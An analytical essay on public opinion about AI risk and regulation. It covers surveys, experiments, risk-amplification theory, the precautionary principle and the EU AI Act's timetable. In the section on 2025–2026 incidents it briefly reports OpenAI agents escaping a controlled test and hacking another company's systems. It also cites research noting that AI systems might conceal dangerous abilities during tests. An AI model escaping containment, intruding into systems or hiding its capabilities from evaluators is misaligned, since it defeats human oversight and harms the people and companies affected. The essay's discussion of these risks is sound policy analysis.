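National culture is an older explanation of why some publics want more rules. In 2024 the communication researcher Bartosz Wilczek and colleagues compared ten European countries on uncertainty avoidance, Geert Hofstede's measure of how uncomfortable people in a society are with unclear or unpredictable situations. People in countries that scored higher were more likely to worry that nobody would be accountable for what AI does, and people with that worry tended to want governments, rather than industry, to regulate AI. But the study covers only ten countries, and differences in wealth, size or bureaucracy could easily have produced the same pattern.

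Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores do not explain the later seven-country results. Brazil scores highest of the seven and Britain second lowest, after China, yet the British had the strongest preference for safety and the Brazilians had one of the weaker ones.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) traces how fears about AI lead to support for regulation within one country. The German government commissioned a telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023, in which about 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. The paper analyses the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows to each variable from those it directly depends on and a table of probabilities for each variable. An algorithm chose the arrows that best fit the data, under a few restrictions, such as that opinions about AI cannot affect a person's age or voting intention.

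Fear of AI led to support for legal requirements only indirectly, through opinions of the European Union's planned AI law. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Opinions of the EU's rules in turn went with support for legal requirements:

| Opinion of the EU's rules | Support legal requirements for AI |
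|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 93% |
| Appropriate | 92% |
| Too strict | 73% |
| Don't know | 88% |

Combining these figures with the spread of opinions in each group gives about 91% support among the most fearful people and 88% among the least fearful. Support differs by only 3 points despite the large difference in fear, partly because nearly everyone is in favor, so no attitude can make much difference.

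The middle step is also less informative than it looks. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, yet about 92% had an opinion on whether they were strict enough. Many were probably expressing a general feeling about strictness, and people who dislike strict rules for AI are naturally less keen on legal requirements.

Cremaschi and colleagues built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity. About a fifth of the sample saw it as both and were included in both networks. Among people who saw a risk, support for legal requirements depended on their opinion of the EU's rules and on how they planned to vote, with 95% support on the left and 87% on the right. Among people who saw an opportunity, it depended only on their opinion of the EU's rules. On this account, people who welcome AI judge the policy on its content and are less influenced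 by their politics than people who fear it.

The difference between the two groups could well be due to chance. Each group contained fewer than 100 people who opposed legal requirements, and an algorithm can miss a real connection when it has so few cases to learn from. The German data provide stronger evidence that most people who see AI as an opportunity also want legal requirements, since over a third of respondents saw it as an opportunity and nine in ten Germans want such requirements.

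### Does optimism rest on trust?

People may be hopeful about AI because they believe competent people are managing its development. If so, their optimism is not a reason to leave AI unregulated.

There is some evidence for this. The 25-country survey that Pew conducted in 2025 asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that people who were mainly excited about AI were generally more trusting than people who were mainly concerned:

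| Country | Trust in | Mainly excited people who trust it | Mainly concerned people who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | European Union | 62% | 30% |
| Brazil | United States | 58% | 30% |
| Mexico | China | 56% | 32% |

The pattern also held for trust in people's own country.

The rows for Brazil and Mexico are hard to reconcile with the idea that optimism depends on trust in whoever governs AI. Brazilians who are excited about AI have little reason to think that American regulators are protecting them, and Mexicans have even less reason to think that Chinese regulators are. Some people probably take a favourable view of most things, including AI and foreign governments. Others may like the United States or China and therefore like its technology and its rules. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with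 an unfavourable view. Optimism may also lead to trust, since people who see little danger in AI will think that any government can manage it.

In the seven-country survey, trust in one's own government had a correlation of −0.26 with seeing AI as a risk, but only 0.06 with support for regulation. People who trusted their government tended to see less risk in AI, but they supported regulation about as much as others did. This resembles the British safety regulator's idea of tolerating a risk, which includes trusting that someone is controlling it properly. Biały and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems themselves. Flanders and Nungsari, by contrast, found that confidence in government sometimes went with a less favourable view of AI, though they had controlled for many related attitudes.

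Trust in government to regulate AI varies greatly between countries. According to Stanford HAI, an average of 54% of people in a 2025 Ipsos survey trusted their own government to do so responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%). People in Southeast Asia are also hopeful about AI while Americans are worried, which fits the idea that trust supports optimism. Japan does not fit this pattern, because only 32% of its people trusted their government to regulate AI, yet they are among the most comfortable in the world with robots and driverless cars.

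People in the 2025 Pew survey tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted foreign powers. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

Pew repeated its questions about foreign powers in its 37-country survey in 2026. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or the European Union. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promotes this result, but the lead it describes covers only 12 countries and regions. None of the places that The News International names was in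 the 2025 survey, so China's better showing may partly reflect the added countries rather than changes in opinion.

### Americans who distrust the regulator and want more regulation

Distrust of the government could weaken the link between fear of AI and demand for rules, since people have little reason to ask for regulation from a government they expect to do it badly. Americans are the best test of this because they trust their government least. Pew Research Center found them more evenly divided than Ipsos did, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% not.

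Americans want AI regulated despite their distrust of both Washington and the technology companies. In the seven-country survey, they supported regulation slightly more than the average respondent did, and they preferred safety over innovation by 17 points. That distrust may have affected whom they want to write the rules. They preferred governments to firms by only 3 points, about half the British margin, and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

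Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI seems to follow the party in power much more closely than their wish for regulation does. In Pew's 2025 survey, with a Republican in the White House, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. But the parties hardly differ on how much regulation they want. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project asked people in all 50 states whether the federal government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answered "not far enough".

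Among all respondents, 41% expected federal rules not to go far enough, 27% expected them to go too far, and about a third were not sure. In every state, more people feared too little regulation than too much. The share who feared too little was largest in Missouri and Washington (48%), and the share who feared too much was largest in New York and Tennessee (31%).

The question combines how much regulation people want with how much they expect. Someone who wants light regulation and expects none would answer "not far enough", and so would someone who wants strict regulation and expects light regulation. Someone who wants strict rules and expects to get them has no suitable answer and may well choose "not sure". The 41% who answered "not far enough" therefore want more regulation than they expect, but they may want very different amounts.

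Americans differed far more by age than by party on this question. Of those aged 65 or over, 51% thought the government would not go far enough in regulating AI and 16% thought it would go too far. Among people under 30, the shares were 38% and 35%.

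## What shifts public tolerance of AI risk

In 2021, Americans under 30 were more excited and less concerned about AI than any older group. By June 2026, most of them were more concerned than excited. A single survey cannot explain this change, but repeated surveys show when opinion moved, which rules out some causes, and experiments can test whether a particular message moves it.

### A jump in 2023, then a rise among the young

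McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the percentage of Americans who told Pew each year that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
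| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Ipsos, which polls people in many countries, also found a jump between those years and little movement afterwards, so American politics alone cannot explain the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in the spring of 2023 well-known researchers and executives called for a pause in AI development and warned of extinction. The timing does not show whether people were reacting to the chatbot, the warnings or the amount of news about both.

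Many of the people who became mainly concerned had probably felt equally concerned and excited before. Over the same year, the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

The national figure has hardly moved since, although AI systems have improved greatly, so better AI does not seem to raise concern by itself. But concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Some of the rise among young people is due to turnover, because about a quarter of the under-30 group turns 30 over three years and younger people replace them. Turnover alone would explain the 13-point rise only if the newcomers were 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, so most of the rise must come from young adults who changed their minds.

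Adults under 30 have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share who expect it to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Most polls found the same shift among adults of all ages, though its size varied. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded the steepest rise in pessimism, while YouGov (2026) found no significant change over a shorter period.

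| Pollster | Period | Share expecting AI to cut US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | April 2025 to March 2026 | 56% → 70% |
| McClain and Park (Pew) | 2024 to 2026 | 64% → 71% |
| Gallup | 2025 to 2026 | 73% → 79% |
| YouGov | September 2025 to February 2026 | No significant change (63% in February) |

Expecting fewer jobs could make young people less tolerant of AI risk, because AI would seem more harmful and they would have less to gain from it. However, these polls show only that the two opinions changed in the same years.

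Americans have also become less hopeful about AI. Research!America, an alliance that campaigns for medical research, asked them whether AI has tremendous potential to improve life or presents significant risks, such as job loss or data abuse. From 2020 to 2026, the share choosing potential fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share choosing risks rose from about 33% to 49%. The "not sure" group also shrank, so some of the people now choosing risks had no opinion before.

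None of this made people use AI less. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Tolerance therefore rose in practice, much as Theusch, the truck driver, puts up with a technology he would not have chosen.

Polls from autumn 2026 continue the trend. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in a September AP-NORC poll. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator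 is a progressive polling project, which might affect its question wording but is less likely to explain a change between two of its own polls.

### What extinction headlines do

Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, a headline about human extinction would make them care less about discrimination.

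The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or potential benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the extinction headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. At least within a single survey, greater fear of catastrophe did not seem to displace worry about present harms.

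Legislatures cannot make time for a new issue as easily as people can take on a new worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but notes that the experiments leave open whether such warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Changing what people expect to gain

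Warnings change how dangerous people think AI is. An experiment testing whether optimism makes people accept more danger would instead need to raise expectations of AI's benefits in a randomly chosen group, then measure both how dangerous participants think AI is and how much danger they would accept.

Suppose people who have read nothing about an AI system's benefits rate its danger at 7 out of 10 and would accept 5, while people who have read about its benefits rate the danger at 6.4 and would accept 5.8. The gap between perceived and acceptable danger is 2 points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Of that 1.4-point difference, 0.6 comes from seeing less danger and 0.8 from accepting more.

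Existing experiments support the claim that expecting benefits makes a technology look safer, but they don't show that it makes people willing to accept more risk from AI. The affect heuristic experiments randomly assigned texts about benefits, but they measured perceived risk and did not include AI. Liu and colleagues measured how much risk people would accept from driverless cars, but they varied the number of deaths rather than the benefits. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants headlines about AI's benefits. However, they designed the study to test whether warnings distract people, and the university's account doesn't include results for the group that saw those headlines.

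### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument might shift people's views more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 with the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions for another 13.

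Respondents to the anonymous survey chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median could move only in whole ranges, so this shift doesn't mean that estimates rose by 20 points. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

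How far people moved depended on how much they said they already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers changed their views most, since an hour of argument adds more to what they know. But participants rated their familiarity only in the second survey. Those who had just learned a great deal may have realised how little they knew before, which would put the people who changed most in the "a little" row. The expert row includes only two people.

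The audience was already more concerned about AI than the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible pressure. They were also studying their own event, and they measured its effect the same evening, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

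### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that anyone who wants the public to demand AI regulation should not focus on extinction. They think reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover to compare the warnings with. They write as advocates whose stated aim is to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation.

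An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response. Extinction came last overall and was last or second to last for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

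The method would produce a ranking even if none of the messages persuaded anyone to act. Its results also depend heavily on the wording of a few sentences. One message about a chatbot that acted as a therapist was unpopular enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. The paper's focus groups also weaken its case for talking about jobs, because people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

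Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines make people more afraid of extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that people call such messages uncompelling. These findings are compatible, because a person may think catastrophe is more likely after reading a headline and still be more willing to sign a petition about her children's chatbots than one about extinction.

Other polling fits the argument that nearby harms matter more. The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed having them in their own community. But people often object to large buildings near their homes, so part of this opposition may have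 little to do with AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinion about nuclear war although most viewers had never experienced one. They reply that people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a catastrophe people haven't experienced can still change public opinion if they have seen something like it.

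### What an accident signals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Slovic used the accident in his 1987 article on the perception of risk to show that a death toll is a poor guide to an accident's consequences. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power, and costs for the whole industry. A train wreck may kill many people but have little wider effect, because people think they understand trains.

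Slovic's explanation was that people can take a small accident in a poorly understood technology as a signal that worse ones may follow. The effect is strongest for hazards that score high on dread and the unknown.

Treating an accident as a signal can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a new technology is well controlled, with a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and a 10% chance that it is badly controlled, with one every 20 years. She expects an accident with a yearly probability of about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05). If an accident happens in the first year, the chance that the technology is badly controlled rises to

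0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 85%

The accident raises her estimate of the yearly risk sevenfold, to about 4.2%, even if it hurt nobody. One more train wreck would hardly change her view of trains, because she already has a good idea of how often they crash.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues built this idea into a wider account, the social amplification of risk framework. News organisations, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends select and interpret the information they pass on about an event, which can strengthen or weaken the public's sense of danger. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new laws and distrust of similar technologies. The framework is useful for tracing how an accident without deaths could damage an industry. It is much less useful for predicting which accidents will do so, because almost any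 outcome can be described afterwards as either amplification or its opposite.

People may overestimate how much the Three Mile Island accident contributed to the decline of the American nuclear industry. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Search data provide the clearest sign that an AI incident moved the public. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 warnings and an international summit on AI safety. They rose only in late August 2025, after news stories about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, including the teenager Adam Raine. Searches measure attention rather than changes of opinion, but the timing fits both Slovic's account and the argument for concrete harms,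 since parents could easily imagine the same thing happening to their own child.

A more obvious candidate for an AI Three Mile Island came a year later. OpenAI said that in the summer of 2026 its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. In September a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist still there, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%.

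Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll of 1,277 Americans, taken soon afterwards, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The margin of error was 3 points. If the earlier poll was about as large, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so chance could easily explain the rise. The "new high" is also weak evidence of a rise. If the pollsters asked every month from March to September and opinion never changed, the latest of the seven results would still be the highest about one time in seven.

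In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Inattention cannot fully explain this stability, because 69% of the people in the Reuters poll had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. A better explanation may be that both questions are about AI's effects on current or everyday life, so someone could become much more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing either answer.

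The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in mid-September about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, compares this poll with one from October 2025, in which 53% thought that outcome likely, and concludes that belief "rose on cue". But the two polls asked different questions, and someone who puts the chance at 10% might well call that a moderate risk without thinking it likely.

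YouGov's headlines suggest that worry about AI really did rise in September in both the United States and Britain. The British article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, followed a week of warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were still optimistic about AI's scientific advances and wanted to slow its development but not stop it, so they seem to have stayed hopeful. If they did, the warnings raised the danger people saw more than they lowered the benefits people expected.

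A poll already under way when news breaks would give a better measurement. People interviewed the day before and the day after differ mainly in whether they have heard the news, so the gap between their answers estimates its effect. The September polls came after the warnings, and pollsters could compare them only with surveys taken at least a month earlier, with plenty else happening in between.

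On this evidence, no AI incident has yet had a measured effect on opinion like the one people attribute to Three Mile Island. Some people who study voters expect such an effect. In The Argument's discussion of its polling, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after it happened.

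### The same news, two publics

American liberals and conservatives have reacted very differently to the past three years of AI news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If each group were a third of the population and everyone else's level of concern stayed the same, the national average would have risen by only 6 points.

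This resembles Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which readers with different worldviews disagreed more once experts they saw as like themselves took opposite sides. Politicians have now taken sides on AI. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction, and Senator Bernie Sanders promoted a bill to ban superintelligence. But the gap may be due as much to which party holds the White House, since Democrats have less reason to trust a Republican government to manage the danger. In terms of social amplification, one set of sources may have amplified the same warnings that the other played down.

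Democrats and Republicans remain closer on whether to regulate AI than on how serious its risks are. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A few weeks later, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Navigator Research they wanted more AI regulation.

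## Public opinion and precautionary regulation of AI

In autumn 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. A government that responds must regulate before anyone can show how much harm AI will cause, and the evidence is weakest for the worst possible harms. Officials have faced the same problem with chemicals, food and the climate, and the best-known rule for handling it is the precautionary principle.

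### What the principle requires

Governments adopted the most widely cited version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a state that faces a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This requires less than the principle's reputation suggests, because a state can still decline to act if the threat is small or the remedy costs too much.

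The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) applies the principle to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Officials may invoke it only after scientists have identified a possible danger and found that they cannot measure it with enough certainty. Any measure must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with what regulators already do elsewhere. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, which the Commission wrote is sometimes the right choice. They must review the measure as the science improves.

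The Commission also gave public opinion a formal role. Officials have to take account of people's fears about new risks and consider whether the public will accept each option when they compare costs and benefits. Scientists cannot settle alone how much risk is acceptable for society, because that decision is "an eminently political responsibility". Public worry partly prompted the document. When presenting it to the press, the European Commission (2000) recalled that recent events, most notoriously mad cow disease, had undermined public confidence.

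Neither text mentions AI. Some of what people fear from AI, such as job losses, is not damage to health or the environment, but an epidemic that someone started with AI's help would harm health.

### Who has to prove what

Principle 15 is a weak form of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The strong form requires the developer to prove that a product is safe before selling it. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 came close to the strong form when they declared that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

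European law already applies the strong form to a few kinds of product. According to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that theirs are safe. The European Commission allowed officials to shift the burden to the producer in other individual cases, but refused to make this a general rule.

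| Evidence about the product | Wait for proof of harm | Weak precaution | Strong precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows serious harm | Restrict | Restrict | Forbid |
| Shows safety | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Inconclusive | Allow | Allow, but the government may restrict | Forbid until the developer shows safety |

Precautionary and permissive regulation differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with advanced AI. Whether a system is allowed then depends on the default rule, and optimists and pessimists would choose different defaults. Suppose an AI system brings one unit of benefit if it works well and does ten units of damage if it fails. Allowing it is worthwhile on average if the chance of failure is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. An optimist who puts the chance at 1% will want the system allowed until somebody proves it harmful, while a pessimist who puts it at 20% will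 want it forbidden until somebody proves it safe.

The benefit matters as much as the danger. If the pessimist came to expect three units of benefit instead of one, she could accept a chance of failure of up to 3 in 13, or 23%. She would then change her mind about the default even if she still thought the system had a 20% chance of going wrong. The two routes from optimism to tolerance are the same as before, but here they change her view of who should bear the burden of proof.

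The default also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. A company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm has little reason to look for harm. If it has to prove safety first, it has a strong reason to pay for tests, but also to make them easy to pass. The Commission wanted precautionary measures to be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, which creates some of the same incentive to test without a ban.

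The strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires proof of safety, could amount to a ban on advanced AI, because testers can show that a system does something dangerous but can hardly show that it never will. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a system might conceal dangerous abilities during tests. To avoid a ban, regulators would have to accept something weaker than proof, such as evidence that satisfies an independent inspector.

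### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Holding back a new medicine until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease. In the case of AI, a rule against taking any risk that nobody can rule out would stop a company from releasing a system that might help a terrorist, but it would also stop a government from delaying that system, because people might die whom its medical discoveries would have saved.

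Sunstein thought people miss this because they look at only one of the risks. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, dislike losses more than missed gains, and tend to trust nature more than human inventions. If so, the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only to people who have already decided which danger counts. Techno-pessimists could cite it against AI, and techno-optimists against delay. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (2002) made a related complaint that the precautionary approach is deeply ambiguous and lacks clear definitions and sound logical foundations. He also noted that the European Commission itself admitted governments could use the principle to disguise protectionism.

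Sunstein accepted that the objection does not apply to the weak form, which he thought was sensible and hardly anyone would dispute. In the case of AI, some people do dispute it. Andreessen put the precautionary principle on his list of bad ideas without distinguishing its forms, and anyone who says that governments should regulate AI only after someone has shown harm is rejecting the weak form too.

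Defenders of a stronger principle have tried to limit when it applies. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. For example, a rule to prevent anything that could plausibly kill everyone would require governments to delay a dangerous AI system. The rule would not forbid the delay, however many medicines arrived late, unless the delay itself could plausibly kill everyone. This answers Sunstein only if the delay could not. Some people argue that it could, because a careful country that delays may let a careless one build the system first.

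The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they lack reliable probabilities, some options have outcomes they could not accept, and they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. People who are content with life as it is may meet the last condition, but techno-optimists will deny it. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and end poverty cares a great deal about those gains, so this argument for caution does not apply to her, even if she agrees about the danger.

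The Commission responded by requiring officials to count the costs of acting as well as those of not acting. This brings the principle closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but I think critics would go too far in saying the two are the same. Officials often have to decide when nobody can supply the numbers, and the principle at least allows them to act in those cases.

### Europe, America and genetically modified food

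The EU's AI law seems to fit the reputation of Europeans as cautious and Americans as risk-takers. If this difference were cultural, it should be long-standing and appear in most areas of regulation.

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel tested whether national temperament explains the differences between American and European health, safety and environmental rules. From about 1960 to 1990, the United States more often had the stricter rules. It banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, well before the European Community acted as firmly. After about 1990, Europe more often did. National temperament is unlikely to explain a reversal within a generation. Vogel attributed it to political changes in public alarm, the preferences of people in office and the amount of scientific evidence officials needed before acting, which moved in different directions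 in the United States and Europe.

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener edited with three colleagues, casts doubt on the view that Europe is generally more cautious about risk than the United States. Its contributors noted that most comparisons cover a few famous disputes, so they drew a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. On average the two were close, with a small shift towards greater European strictness. They were cautious about different risks. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, for instance, while the United States was stricter about blood donors who might carry mad cow disease.

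The books disagree less than they seem to, because a random sample consists mostly of risks that few voters have heard of, while Vogel wrote about risks that became political issues. AI is now a political issue, so his account is probably the better guide to AI regulation.

Genetically modified food is the standard example of European caution. In 1992 American regulators decided to treat food from modified plants much like any other food, and farmers grew modified soya and maize widely from 1996. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. Shipments of modified American soya reached Europe that autumn. Mad cow disease was biologically unrelated to modified crops, but Europeans had just seen their regulators give false reassurance about food. The EU approved no new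 modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

The dispute became international. In January 2000, governments agreed on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms. Its information service, the Biosafety Clearing-House, notes that the protocol's objective refers to the precautionary approach of Principle 15. The European Commission published its policy paper on the precautionary principle within days. European Sources Online's *The European Commission unveiled its long-awaited policy paper on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the paper as a defence against attacks from industry, the United States and the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

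On this evidence, European policy followed public opinion, but US policy did not. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of Americans thought genetically modified food was generally unsafe to eat, while 37% of Americans and 88% of the scientists surveyed thought it was safe. Congress did not require labels until 2016, twenty years after the crops spread.

The American and European publics both worried about genetically modified crops, but their governments adopted opposite policies. American regulators had not had a failure like mad cow disease, and the crops had powerful supporters among farmers and seed companies. The crops were also already in the fields by the time most people had an opinion, so any restriction would have taken away something people already had. AI resembles the American case in this respect, because more than a billion people were using it before most governments had decided on any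 rules.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most precautionary AI law of the three largest powers, but it has postponed much of it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit, are legal under strict conditions, and most other AI faces few duties or none. For high-risk uses, the law is close to the strong form of precaution because developers have to show that they meet the conditions before putting a system on the market, though in most cases they assess themselves.

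| Duty under the EU's AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

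The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, amended the EU AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems without weakening those on risk management, data and human oversight. The public policy scholar Philip Haynes adds, in the ALFIE essay *EU AI Act implementation*, that it simplified the rules for smaller organisations.

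The delay goes against public opinion, at least in Germany. Nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements for AI in 2023, and the German public rated AI that decides on hiring and dismissal as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. The rules for hiring are among those that will take effect 16 months late. The new ban on sexual images fits public opinion much better. Legislators postponed duties that few people have heard of and added protection against a harm that parents can easily picture, as one would expect if vivid cases move voters more than general worry does.

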